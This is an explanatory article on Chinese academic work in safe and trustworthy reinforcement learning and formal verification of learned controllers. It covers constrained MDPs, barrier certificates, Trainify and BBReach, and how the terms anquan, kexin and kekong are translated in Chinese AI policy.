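# Chinese academic research on safe and trustworthy reinforcement learning, and its policy setting

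## Safe reinforcement learning and the Chinese vocabulary of safety

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by reward. The system acts, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher scores. Engineers use it to control robots and vehicles and, more recently, to shape the answers of language models. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits that the system must stay within while it seeks higher scores. Chinese universities, state laboratories and companies work on such methods under a government that calls in its documents for AI that is *anquan* (roughly "safe"), *kexin* (roughly "trustworthy") and *kekong* (roughly "controllable"). These terms are less precise than the mathematics, and their English translations vary. The mathematics comes first here because it does not differ between countries.

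### Why reward alone is not enough

Take a small wheeled robot that delivers parcels in a city. At each moment it is in some *state*: its position, its speed, and whatever its sensors register nearby. It takes an *action*, such as braking or steering left, and a new state follows with a probability that depends only on the present state and the action. Mathematicians call a problem of this kind a Markov decision process. Each step also brings a *reward*, r. The *policy*, written π, is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each state, and it may involve chance. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

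J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here E is the average over everything that might happen on a trip. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, lets the designer give later rewards less weight. For a short trip, γ can be 1.

Suppose the designer awards 100 points for a delivered parcel and deducts one point for every second of travel. The road round the block takes 60 seconds and earns 40 points. Cutting across a busy pavement takes 40 seconds and earns 60. The trained system will take the pavement, because nothing in the reward concerns the people walking on it.

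The designer could subtract a penalty for crossing. A penalty of 10 changes nothing, since the short cut still earns 50 points, more than the long route. A penalty of 25 keeps the robot on the road until roadworks stretch the long route to 80 seconds and lower its value to 20 points. The robot then takes the short cut again, because it earns 35. A fixed penalty is a guess about how much time a crossing is worth, and changes to the streets can make that guess wrong.

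### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual remedy keeps harm out of the reward altogether. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the framework to the mathematician Eitan Altman, who set it out in 1999. A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, has a second number at each step, the *cost* c, which measures harm or rule-breaking. The expected total cost of a policy has the same form as its expected reward:

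C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ]

The problem is then to

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where d is a limit that the designer sets in advance. There can be several costs, each with its own limit: one for pavements, say, and another for excessive speed.

Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 1 whenever it cuts across the pavement, and the limit d is 0.1. With the original travel times, the best policy takes the short cut on one trip in ten, chosen at random. Its expected cost is exactly 0.1 and its expected reward is 42 points, two more than if the robot always took the road. Altman showed that such randomising can be necessary, because a policy without randomness may earn less reward than the limit allows. If the roadworks return, the limit still holds and nobody has to guess a new penalty.

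When there are few states and their probabilities are known, a standard calculation called linear programming finds the best policy. A robot with a camera faces too many states for that, so it has to learn by trial and error. It commonly does so with an algorithm that adjusts the penalty automatically through a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the cost that rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls when the robot is below it.

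The limits in safe reinforcement learning cover only the harms that the designer includes in the cost function. If the designer leaves out cyclists, a driving policy can satisfy every limit and still hit one. Kushwaha and colleagues therefore treat choosing the right objective, which is the subject of alignment research, as a complement to safe reinforcement learning rather than part of it.

### How strong a guarantee

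A robot that crosses a crowded pavement on one trip in ten is safe only in a weak sense. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) distinguishes seven ways of writing a safety limit. Yanan Sui, the third author, works at Tsinghua University in Beijing. For most purposes, the seven can be grouped into three levels of strictness.

The weakest is the limit on *average cost*, C(π) ≤ d, because it doesn't restrict how harm is distributed across trips. A policy meets a limit of 0.1 if it makes ten crossings on one trip and none on the other ninety-nine, or if it makes one crossing in ten trips.

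A *limit on the probability of harm*, or chance constraint, concerns whether anything goes wrong at all during a trip. Let U be the set of unsafe states, for instance those in which the robot is within half a metre of a pedestrian. The condition is

P( the robot enters U at any step ) ≤ δ

With δ at 0.01, at most one trip in a hundred may include such an encounter. Few algorithms handle this condition directly. Most researchers replace it with an easier one, which keeps the expected number of unsafe steps under 0.01. This also keeps the probability of at least one unsafe step under 0.01, because that probability can never exceed the expected number. The substitute is stricter than the original condition, sometimes much stricter. A robot that enters U on one trip in two hundred and stays there for 50 steps meets the chance constraint, with a probability of 0.005, but violates the substitute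 because its expected count is 0.25.

The strictest guarantee allows *no violation in any state* that the robot visits:

P( cₜ ≤ ξ ) = 1 at every step t

where ξ is the highest cost that a single step may carry, often zero. Kushwaha and colleagues give the torque of a robot's motors as an example, because exceeding the limit even once can destroy the hardware. Under this condition the delivery robot has to give up the short cut and settle for 40 points. Wachi and colleagues describe the trade in general terms: conditions that must hold with certainty usually bring more safety and less reward.

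A rule that must always hold can also limit a total. For example, a city might let the robot spend at most five seconds on the pavement on each trip. Wachi and colleagues show that such a rule can be turned into a step-by-step one if the robot keeps track of its remaining allowance. The allowance starts at five seconds and falls by one for each second on the pavement, and once it reaches zero the robot may not be on the pavement.

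To stay within strict limits, a robot has to look ahead. A robot travelling at full speed towards a child two metres away has broken no rule yet, but if it needs three metres to stop, it can no longer avoid a collision. A guarantee for every state therefore has to keep the robot inside the *feasible region*, the set of states from which some policy can stay safe forever. Researchers use formal verification and tools such as barrier certificates to prove that a learned policy never enters an unsafe state. Even then, "probability 1" refers to the mathematical model of the street, and the robot could still hit someone if it slides on ice that the model leaves out.

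### Safe while learning, or only afterwards

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so a system can break safety limits while it is still training. Kushwaha and colleagues define the field's aim as respecting those limits in both training and use. Much of the work does not guarantee this. In Wachi and colleagues' table of algorithms, most of the methods that learn by acting in their environment under an average-cost limit have no proof of safety. Five have a proof only for the finished policy, and only DOPE has a guarantee for training as well. Guarantees are more common for limits that must hold at every step, where seven of the eight methods listed under a fixed limit have them both during and after training.

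The difference matters less when the early mistakes happen in a simulator, where the delivery robot can hit virtual pedestrians without hurting anyone. The policy's behavior on a real street then matters most. If the robot must keep learning in the city, engineers often add a safety filter, a separate piece of software that checks each proposed action and replaces dangerous ones. They can also train the policy entirely from recorded trips, which endangers nobody during training but does not guarantee that the policy will be safe afterward. Wachi and colleagues list five such methods under average-cost limits, and for three of them the guarantee covers only the training.

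### The institutions

Six Chinese bodies recur in the funding and regulation of this work. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) is the main funder of basic research. The Ministry of Science and Technology plans the state's larger, directed research programmes. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (the "industry ministry") oversees the technology industries and issues standards for them. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank and testing body under the industry ministry.

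*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the Cyberspace Administration of China as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, works under the administration and has published an AI Safety Governance Framework each September since 2024. Sheehan and Singer stress that the second version is not binding, but they expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards faster than the United States does.

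### Anquan, kekong and kexin

The Cyberspace Administration's announcement of that second version uses all three words together, in a phrase that Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* translates as a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" environment for AI development. The smooth English translation obscures much about the original Chinese.

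*Anquan* (安全) covers both safety, meaning freedom from accidents, and security, meaning protection from attacks or from threats to order. English-speaking researchers tend to keep these apart; *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) treats them as two disciplines that now have to work together. A Chinese official can write 坚持发展和安全并重, as TC260 does in the principles of its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), without choosing between the two meanings, but a translator has to choose. In the English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), the matching line reads "equal emphasis on development and security", although the title uses "safety". Another heading in the same text uses both words, "Safety and security risks".

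Translators also disagree with one another, and with their own earlier work. CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* (2025) calls the second version of the framework a "security" framework. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translates many Chinese documents, rendered a 2018 formula of Xi Jinping's as "security, reliability, and controllability" in CAICT's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), but as "safety, reliability, and controllability" in Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Anyone who searches translations for "AI safety" alone will miss relevant texts. For example, DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a think-tank white paper has "AI Security" in its title, although an early passage on public worries about AI starts with Isaac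 Asimov's laws of robotics.

TC260's 2026 framework counts both a robot injuring someone and a foreign government cutting off the supply of chips as *anquan* risks. A cost function can measure the injury, but a delivery robot's policy cannot affect the chip supply. The word also covers political order. The 2024 framework lists "ideological security" among the things that AI-generated content may threaten, and Sheehan and Singer identify control of politically sensitive content as the main force behind China's binding AI rules. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) calls key parts of the state's view "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Its main example is a set of standards from the Cyberspace Administration, so the criticism applies far more to language models than to physical constraints such as braking distances. But the mathematics of a cost limit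 is the same whatever the cost measures, and a language model's cost can count instructions for making a bomb or criticism of the party.

*Kekong* (可控), "controllable", has two meanings that can appear in the same speech. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China must build AI hardware and software that are 自主可控, meaning a national capacity in chips and basic software. Later, discussing risk, he called for laws and warning systems to 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控 (ensure that AI itself is safe, reliable and controllable). CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025), a side-by-side translation from a Washington think tank, translates the first phrase as "autonomous, controllable", which an English reader could easily take to mean a machine that acts on its own. The Georgetown translators' "autonomously controllable" is hardly clearer. *Zizhu* (自主), the "autonomous" part,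 is a national goal in Xi's speech but a source of danger in TC260's 2026 framework, which warns that models with growing autonomy may become harder to control and interrupt.

Control in that technical sense also differs from a cost limit. The delivery robot might always keep off the pavement and still ignore an operator's command to stop, unless its designers have made obeying that command a separate requirement. When TC260 demands that AI remain under human control at all times, it has in mind loss of control in the sense that people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system.

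*Kexin* (可信) means trustworthy or dependable. TC260's 2026 principles include the aim of promoting the trustworthy application of AI worldwide (促进人工智能全球可信应用), under a heading that pairs trustworthiness with the prevention of loss of control. "Trustworthy" matches the language of the G20 and the European Union, which CAICT cites with approval, but this shared wording makes the term's meaning look more settled than it is. CAICT's 2021 white paper names stability, explainability and fairness as the core concerns, and its description of trustworthy AI adds privacy, clear responsibility and controllability. By that standard, a delivery robot with a proven cost limit would still fall short if nobody could explain its choices or if it served some neighbourhoods worse than others. Chinese computer scientists had earlier used *kexin* more narrowly, for software that does what its specification requires.

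## From trustworthy software to trustworthy AI, 2007–2021

The narrower, software sense of *kexin* took shape in a ten-year NSFC research programme that began at the end of 2007, 可信软件基础研究 ("Fundamental Research for Trustworthy Software"). One of its leading figures was He Jifeng, a computer scientist at East China Normal University in Shanghai. Chinese accounts credit him with proposing "trustworthy AI" ten years later, so the programme is the obvious place to look for the phrase's original meaning.

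### The 2007 programme

In the programme's closing review, *“可信软件基础研究”重大研究计划结题综述*, He Jifeng, Shan Zhiguang and colleagues (2018) explain the programme's purpose through three software failures. In 1996 a faulty data conversion in the guidance software destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket 40 seconds after launch. On 1 November 2005 a software upgrade went wrong and halted the Tokyo Stock Exchange. The third example, the WannaCry ransomware, spread in May 2017, so it cannot have been a reason for starting the programme in 2007. But it was an attack, while the other two were accidents, so its inclusion shows that *kexin* covered both meanings of *anquan*, safety and security.

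The review defines something as *kexin* if its behaviour and results are predictable when it pursues a given goal. Trustworthy software always behaves as people expect, and it keeps running when something disturbs it. This is a demanding standard for how closely a program matches its goal, but it does not cover whether the goal is good, so tax software can meet it while applying an unfair tax law.

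The NSFC's first call for proposals, *重大研究计划“可信软件基础研究”2007年度项目指南* (2007), lists four problems: how to measure trustworthiness, how to build and verify trustworthy software, how to control software that changes while it runs, and how to secure the computers and networks it runs on. Formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and proving what programs do, mainly address the second problem. The topics include formal models of embedded and networked software, verification that scales to large programs, and a theory of "approximate" correctness, which suggests that the planners did not expect exact proofs everywhere.

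The programme always covered more than proof, however. The NSFC chose four topics for its larger grants in 2007: measurement, risk management in software projects, test environments for fields such as aerospace and finance, and secure computing on virtual machines. Verification was part of the first and third topics, but none was about proof alone.

### What counts as a proof

A railway crossing shows what these researchers meant by proof. They begin with a *specification*, a precise statement of the property they want:

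whenever a train is on the road, the gate is down.

The next step is a *model* of everything the trains, the gate and its controller can do. Suppose a train passes a sensor, reaches the road 30 seconds later and clears it after 40. The controller needs up to five seconds to react and the gate up to ten to close, so the gate should be down within 15 seconds.

The last step is to check every case in the model. Say the line has two tracks, and the controller lowers the gate when a train passes the sensor and raises it when a train leaves the road. Tests with one train at a time will all succeed. But if a second train passes the sensor while the first is still on the road, the gate will rise when the first train leaves and be up when the second arrives. A model checker, a program that searches all the states of a model, would find this sequence. If time is counted in whole seconds, each track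 has 41 states (empty, or one of 40 positions), the gate has 11 and the controller's delay has 6, giving 41 × 41 × 11 × 6 = 110,946 combinations, few enough for a computer to search quickly.

A controller can fix this by counting the trains between the sensor and the far side of the road, and raising the gate only when the count is zero. A short argument, rather than a search, then shows that the gate is down whenever a train is on the road. The count is at least one from the moment a train passes the sensor until it clears the road. The controller orders the gate down within five seconds, and then does not order it up until the train has gone. The gate is therefore down from second 15 to second 40, and the train is on the road only from second 30 to second 40. This argument holds for any number of tracks, while a search for ten tracks would have to cover about 9 × 10¹⁷ combinations, which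 is why researchers put so much work into arguments that avoid listing cases.

A gate that never opens also satisfies the specification, so the engineers have to add a requirement that it eventually opens. As with the delivery robot on ice, the proof covers only what is in the model. This model leaves out the possibility that a worn motor takes 30 seconds to close the gate.

### Spacecraft, trains and payments

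The programme funded 102 projects, with applications ranging from systems much like the crossing to ones that had little in common with it. In spaceflight, He Jifeng and colleagues report methods and tools for assuring embedded software, which engineers used on the Chang'e lunar missions, and a scoring standard that replaced qualitative acceptance reviews of spacecraft software with graded ones. The railway work produced a communications chip for trains and an energy-saving control system for heavy freight locomotives. The control system ran on a working locomotive for more than a year.

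The size of the software was a constraint throughout. The programme aimed for core modules of around ten thousand lines of code in aerospace, and networked systems of around a million lines in finance and government. The larger systems have good operating records, but this evidence of success is mostly statistical, and nobody had checked every case. A fraud-detection system for the payment service Alipay, which covered more than 400 million users, took 65 milliseconds on average to assess a transaction and let over 96% of payments straight through. Online tax systems went through more than 1,000 versions, and for four years none caused a major failure.

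The clearest success for formal analysis was in security. Researchers in the programme found a flaw in the interface of TPM 2.0, an international standard for chips that protect cryptographic keys and check the integrity of computers, which led to a change in the standard. The review cites a paper on rail and space systems that is closer to robotics. It covers model checking while a machine is running, looking only a short way ahead in the machine's behaviour. A safety filter for a delivery robot has to solve a similar problem before each action.

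The review concludes that the programme met its goals and brought China into the front rank internationally. Three of its eight authors worked for the NSFC, so this is the funder's own assessment. The programme also built on existing research schools. *Basic research in computer science and software engineering at SKLCS* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2008), which appeared as the programme was getting under way, lists concurrency and real-time systems among the topics of the State Key Laboratory of Computer Science, at the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The NSFC added ten years of support and a common vocabulary for groups in several cities. Two of these groups, at He Jifeng's own university and the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha, supplied authors for the review. Nanjing University led the project that combined the programme's results.

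### Two events in 2017

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its national plan for AI, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017). The plan calls for AI that is 安全、可靠、可控, which DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) renders as "safe, reliable, and controllable". The word *kexin* appears only in a passage on social life, where AI is to promote 可信交流, trustworthy communication between people.

He Jifeng and colleagues describe *kexin* as a concept that grew out of *anquan* and *kekao* (可靠, reliable) and that stresses predictability and controllability. Their description includes all three terms of the State Council's formula, although the formula does not include *kexin* itself. Nothing in either text shows that one drew on the other, so the overlap may only reflect vocabulary common in Chinese engineering.

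The State Council relied on testing in its practical demands. It asked for tools to evaluate the safety of algorithms, test platforms that serve several fields, safety certification, and supervision of algorithms from design to use. It listed deep reinforcement learning among the theories to develop but did not mention formal verification.

The second event came in November, four months after the plan, so it cannot have shaped the plan's wording. It was meeting S36 of the Xiangshan Science Conferences, a Chinese series of specialist scientific discussions, where He Jifeng is said to have proposed trustworthy AI (可信人工智能). *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) lists the meeting in a table of early statements on the subject, without naming a speaker, and summarises the meeting's view in one line, which says that trustworthy AI has human, information and physical elements.

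That line is weak evidence for a theory, but it fits the research He Jifeng wanted to do next. In the closing review, which the journal received less than three months after the meeting, he and his colleagues proposed a further ten-year programme on trustworthy intelligent software. One of its subjects was software that joins people, machines and physical things. For the railway crossing, this would mean modelling drivers who try to beat the gate and motors that wear out, as well as the controller. Because drivers do not behave according to a specification, the specification for the whole system becomes much harder to write.

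### From "responsible" to "trustworthy"

Before "trustworthy" became the official term, the government used "responsible". In 2019 the Ministry of Science and Technology set up a national committee on AI governance, which issued a set of principles titled 新一代人工智能治理原则——发展负责任的人工智能 (the second half means "developing *responsible* AI"). The title is given in *中国人工智能的伦理原则及其治理技术发展*, the Chinese edition of the survey *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020). Wu, Huang and Gong considered explainable AI, federated learning, and rigorous safety testing and verification to be among the technologies needed to put such principles into practice, but judged them too immature for wide commercial use.

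In July 2021, CAICT and JD Explore Academy, a research laboratory of the e-commerce company JD, published a white paper with "trustworthy" in its title. The white paper is non-binding, according to its entry in the OECD's register of government initiatives, *White Paper on Trustworthy AI* (2025).

CAICT recommends more legislation on trustworthy AI, commercial insurance against AI risks, and caution in research on artificial general intelligence (systems with broadly human-level abilities). The insurance proposal differs from the software programme, which sought to rule out failures by proof, because insurers assume that some failures will happen and price them.

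The technical recommendations include *federated learning*, in which several organisations train a shared model without handing over their data, and *differential privacy*, which adds random noise so that a result reveals little about any one person. Differential privacy comes with an exact guarantee. If D and D′ are two data sets that differ in one person's record, M is the randomised procedure and S is any set of possible results, then

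P( M(D) ∈ S ) ≤ e^ε × P( M(D′) ∈ S )

With ε at 0.1, one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. So the white paper did include a strict mathematical guarantee. But it protects the privacy of the people in the data, and a controller trained under it could still raise the gate when a train is coming.

### How the list of properties changed

CAICT's framework has five headings. The first, which MacroPolo's *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021) translates as "reliable and controllable", is close to the software definition. The others concern explainability, data protection, the division of responsibility, and the inclusion of different groups of people. The 2007 call had partly covered data protection, since it included secure ways for several parties to compute together.

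The other three, explainability, responsibility and inclusiveness, have much weaker roots there. Explainability was less pressing when people wrote the rules themselves, because an engineer could read the line of code that raises the gate. A trained neural network has no such line. Responsibility depends on laws and contracts, and a program can meet its specification while nobody has settled who pays for an accident. Inclusiveness involves fairness, which has several mathematical definitions. *Trustworthy AI* (2020), an American essay on the same shift from software to AI, points out that some of these are incompatible. Someone has to make a political choice between them before a proof can begin.

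The five headings also have a nearer source than the NSFC programme. MacroPolo found that they match a framework from the consulting firm Deloitte "almost exactly" and are close to the OECD's definition. Its analyst Matt Sheehan takes this as evidence that foreign debates influence Chinese thinking. The Xiangshan meeting came before the European Commission's statements of April and December 2018, in which the European concept took shape, but that does not make the meeting the source of the Chinese list.

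### How much of the formal content survived

There is continuity in people and institutions. He Jifeng links the two phrases, and the Institute of Software went on to lead work on AI standards. SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Trustworthiness Research Working Group*, from a European office that follows Chinese standardisation, lists Xue Yunzhi of the institute as the group's head, with deputies from SenseTime and two other companies. The group's early results were a specification for assessing deep-learning algorithms, and quality criteria and testing methods for machine learning.

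Those results continue the 2007 programme's work on measurement, which had already produced graded reviews for spacecraft and a national standard for measuring the trustworthiness of software. CAICT also took up measurement in April 2021, three months before the white paper, when it opened its first "Trustworthy AI Evaluation" and invited companies to submit products. MacroPolo expected the early tests to be crude. The claim of continuity is therefore right about the word "trustworthy", some of the people, and the practice of testing and grading, but not about proof, which has no visible place in the State Council's plan or in CAICT's five headings.

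The US National Science Foundation ran programmes called Trusted Computing from 2001, Cyber Trust from 2004 and Trustworthy Computing from 2007, and *Trustworthy AI* presents the AI term as their successor. The word's path from software to AI is therefore less distinctively Chinese than a history of China alone would suggest, and China could well have arrived at the same phrase without He Jifeng.

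Proof became less prominent partly for technical reasons. *Trustworthy AI* describes a move from mainly deterministic computing to inherently probabilistic systems. If the railway added a camera and a neural network to detect cars stuck on the crossing, the specification would have to define which of all possible images show a car, and no engineer can write that definition. Testers can measure that the network finds the car in 999 of 1,000 sample images, but this gives no assurance that it will find one in the next snowstorm.

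In 2018, He Jifeng and colleagues proposed a ten-year programme to combine formal methods with data-driven ones, and they named robots and automated industry as areas that needed this combination. They also asked the NSFC for renewable grants. They wrote that some basic problems in the field had been open for more than 40 years, and that reviewers tended to mark down applications to work on them as lacking novelty.

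## Proving that a learned controller is safe, 2018–2026

Four years after He Jifeng and colleagues proposed combining formal methods with data-driven ones, Jin, Tian and colleagues published *Trainify*, which does this for reinforcement learning. Most of them worked in the Shanghai Key Laboratory of Trustworthy Computing at He Jifeng's university, East China Normal. They present their method as continuing the way engineers build trustworthy software, with requirements shaping the system from the start.

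### Why a neural network is hard to verify

The railway crossing had a finite number of states and rules written by a person. A learned policy usually has neither. In Mountain Car, for example, a standard exercise, a car has to climb out of a valley to the hilltop on its right. The car's state consists of a position between −1.2 and 0.6 and a velocity between −0.07 and 0.07. Both are real numbers, so there are infinitely many states, too many for any computer to list.

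The controller's rules are somewhere in its network's weights. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the sums through a nonlinear function, often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each ReLU neuron is therefore either on or off, and the network computes a different linear formula for each pattern of on and off neurons. A network with 400 of these neurons has up to 2⁴⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10¹²⁰, although most never occur.

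Engineers often respond with *reachability analysis*, which computes the set of all states the system could be in after one step, then two, and so on. No method can compute this set exactly for every system of this kind, so the tools compute a larger set that certainly contains it. If the larger set includes no unsafe state, the system is safe. If it does include one, the system may be able to reach that state, or the state may be there only because the set was enlarged.

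The enlargement can grow quickly because each step starts from the previous step's enlarged set. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) applied an existing tool, Polar, to a system with only two variables. The tool's error margin for the network's output was ±0.98 at the third step and ±4.47 at the fourth. On a harder task, a cart on a spring with a rotating arm, another tool, Verisig 2.0, failed when its bound on the controller's action had reached ten million. In simulation, by contrast, the system's set of reachable states grew roughly linearly.

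### Trainify

Most earlier researchers trained a network first and then tried to verify it. Jin and colleagues put verification inside the training loop and changed the network's input so that the result would be easy to check.

They first divide the range of each variable into intervals. One interval of position and one of velocity together make a *box*. The network receives the lower and upper limits of the box the car is in, four numbers in all, rather than the car's exact position and velocity. It therefore produces the same push for every state in a box. Training is otherwise much as usual.

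The next step turns the trained system into a finite model. For a box with positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.02, one query to the network gives the push for the whole box, and the equations of motion then show that the next position must lie between 0 and 0.22. A similar calculation bounds the next velocity. The program draws an arrow from the starting box to each box that the resulting rectangle overlaps. Repeating this for every box the car can reach produces a finite map of everything the car might do, plus some movements that the real car cannot make.

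A model checker can search this map as it would the states of a railway crossing. One requirement for Mountain Car is that the car eventually passes position 0.45, whatever path it takes. Another is that its velocity exceeds 0.02 whenever it is within 0.05 of position 0.2.

If a requirement fails, the checker returns the boxes where it fails. The program splits each box in two, for instance into positions from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.1 to 0.2, and training resumes on the finer boxes. It splits only along the variables the requirement mentions, because halving all n variables would turn one box into 2ⁿ. The cycle repeats until all requirements hold. Computer scientists call the general technique *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, and they had used it on conventional systems for two decades.

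Some counterexamples are false alarms, caused by movements that are possible only in the abstract model. Jin and colleagues split the boxes involved anyway, which adds rounds of training. Vinzent's *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* instead gives ways to tell false alarms from real counterexamples.

Jin and colleagues tested Trainify on six small control tasks, including Mountain Car, a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. They ran 16 checks across these tasks with different requirements and network sizes, and Trainify produced a proof in all of them. For comparison, they trained networks in the ordinary way and gave them to Verisig 2.0, which verified 8 of 16. This comparison somewhat overstates Trainify's advantage, because six of the eight failures involved requirements that Verisig 2.0 does not support. But in three of the eight, the ordinary network broke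 its requirement in simulation, so no tool could have verified it.

Network size hardly affected Trainify's checking time. When the two layers of the Mountain Car network grew from 16 neurons each to 200, the time needed to check that the car reaches the hilltop rose from 27 seconds to 29 with Trainify, and from 46 seconds to more than an hour with Verisig 2.0. Training usually took longer with Trainify. For the pendulum, for example, each round took 771 seconds instead of 501. The rewards were about the same, with Trainify's higher in four of ten comparisons and lower in two.

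The proofs for the pole and for the cart with the rotating arm cover only a fixed number of steps. The method also requires exact equations of motion and a deterministic policy.

Trainify treats time as a series of separate steps, so a robot could in principle clip the corner of an obstacle between two steps. Tian and colleagues, from the same group, extended the idea to continuous motion in a tool called BBReach. It cuts the current set of states along the borders of the boxes, queries the network once for each piece, and calculates which states the system can reach from each piece. It then merges neighbouring pieces to keep their number from growing too fast.

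BBReach verified all 28 of its test networks, which had up to four layers of 200 neurons and controlled systems with two to six variables. Polar verified 24 and Verisig 2.0 verified 11, though Verisig 2.0 cannot handle ReLU networks, which made up half of the tests. On a cruise-control task with six variables, BBReach took about 15 seconds for both a small network and a larger one, while Verisig 2.0 took 113 seconds for the small network and 2,617 for the larger one.

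However, BBReach was checking networks that had been trained with boxes, while its rivals were checking networks that had not. The result is good evidence for designing networks with verification in mind, but it offers little to a company that wants a proof about an ordinary network it already has. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), from Nanjing University, describes another method that builds verification into training. The method needed fewer training steps than Trainify on most tasks, though Trainify's check should be faster because it ignores the inside of the network.

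### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves safety without following the system from step to step. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state. In the version that Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, use for systems that move in steps, it must meet three conditions:

B(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s

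B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s

B(s′) ≤ (1 − λ) B(s) for every state s, where s′ is the state that follows it

Here λ is a constant greater than 0 and at most 1. The third condition ensures that if B is zero or negative at one step, it is also zero or negative at the next. Since B starts at or below zero, it stays there, and the system can never enter an unsafe state, where B is positive.

Suppose the delivery robot is x metres from the centre of a raised path, and its controller removes 30% of that deviation at each step:

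x(t+1) = 0.7 x(t)

The robot starts at most 1 metre from the centre, and the path drops away 2 metres from the centre on either side. So the starting states are those with |x| ≤ 1, and the unsafe ones are those with |x| ≥ 2. As a certificate, try

B(x) = x² − 2.25

At the start x² is at most 1, so B is at most −1.25, and the first condition holds. In the unsafe states x² is at least 4, so B is at least 1.75, and the second holds. For the third, take λ = 0.5. The left side is B(0.7x) = 0.49x² − 2.25, and the right side is 0.5x² − 1.125. Subtracting the right from the left gives

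−0.01x² − 1.125,

which is negative for every x. The robot therefore never leaves the path, however long it drives and wherever in the permitted range it starts.

A failed certificate does not prove that a controller is unsafe. For example, the function x² − 0.5 breaks the first condition because its value at x = 1 is 0.5, but the robot is as safe as before. If the wheels slip so badly that the deviation grows by 10% at each step, however, no certificate can exist, because a robot that starts 1 metre from the centre is more than 2 metres away after eight steps.

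### Training the controller and the certificate together

In the NSFC-funded paper *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2020) train a second network as the certificate at the same time as the controller, because nobody can simply guess a formula such as x² − 2.25 for a neural-network controller. In this kind of training, the program picks sample states and adds a penalty wherever a condition fails. For instance, if B is 0.2 in a starting state, the penalty is 0.2. The third condition depends on both networks, so training can repair a violation by changing the controller's action or by moving the barrier.

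A certificate that meets the conditions at the sampled points may still violate them between those points. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that a second phase therefore has to verify the certificate over the whole state space. Zhao and colleagues do this with an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy a set of formulas or proves that none exist. For the robot, the solver would search for a position where B is zero or negative now and positive one step later. If it proves that no such position exists, and the first two conditions pass similar checks, the robot is safe.

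If the solver finds a violation, training can resume using that counterexample. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024), which is not from a Chinese group, the program adds several points near each counterexample to the training data, because a network trained on the single bad point may correct its behaviour only there.

The Institute of Software in Beijing specialises in this checking. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) use the fact that a ReLU network is linear within each region where the same neurons are switched on. The system can escape only across the border where the certificate, B, is zero, so the program checks only the regions along that border. It finds the first by repeatedly halving a line between a starting state and an unsafe state,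 then spreads from neighbour to neighbour until it has covered the whole border. In each region, a solver checks that the system's motion never points outwards.

The method can prove a certificate either right or wrong, and it settled every test case. The earlier method that Ren and colleagues used for comparison verified only five certificates, all for a system with two variables. But running times rise steeply, from about four seconds for a certificate with 32 neurons for two variables to more than eight hours for one with two layers of 12 neurons for six variables. The systems followed fixed equations, so the certificate was the only neural network involved.

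### When safety is only probable

Real controllers work from imperfect sensors. Suppose the robot misjudges its position by an error e, so that

x(t+1) = 0.7 x(t) − 0.3 e

If the error never exceeds 1.5 metres, the robot still cannot get more than 1.5 metres from the centre, because 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 1.5. But an error that follows a bell curve has no upper limit, and a large enough one can send the robot over the edge from anywhere, so a proof can at most establish a probability that the robot stays on.

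Zhi and colleagues, also from the East China Normal group, built a tool called UniQQ that tries to prove certain safety first and computes bounds on the probability if that fails. One of their results needs a function B that is never negative, is at least L in every unsafe state, and rises by at most c per step on average. Then

P( safe for T steps ) ≥ 1 − ( B(s₀) + cT ) / L

For the robot, B(x) can be x², with L = 4. If the sensor error has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of half a metre, the expected value of x² at the next step is 0.49x² + 0.0225, so c can be 0.0225. A robot that starts 1 metre from the centre stays on the path for 20 steps with a probability of at least 1 − 1.45/4, or about 64%. The true probability is practically 100%, so the bound is correct but too loose to be useful to a customer.

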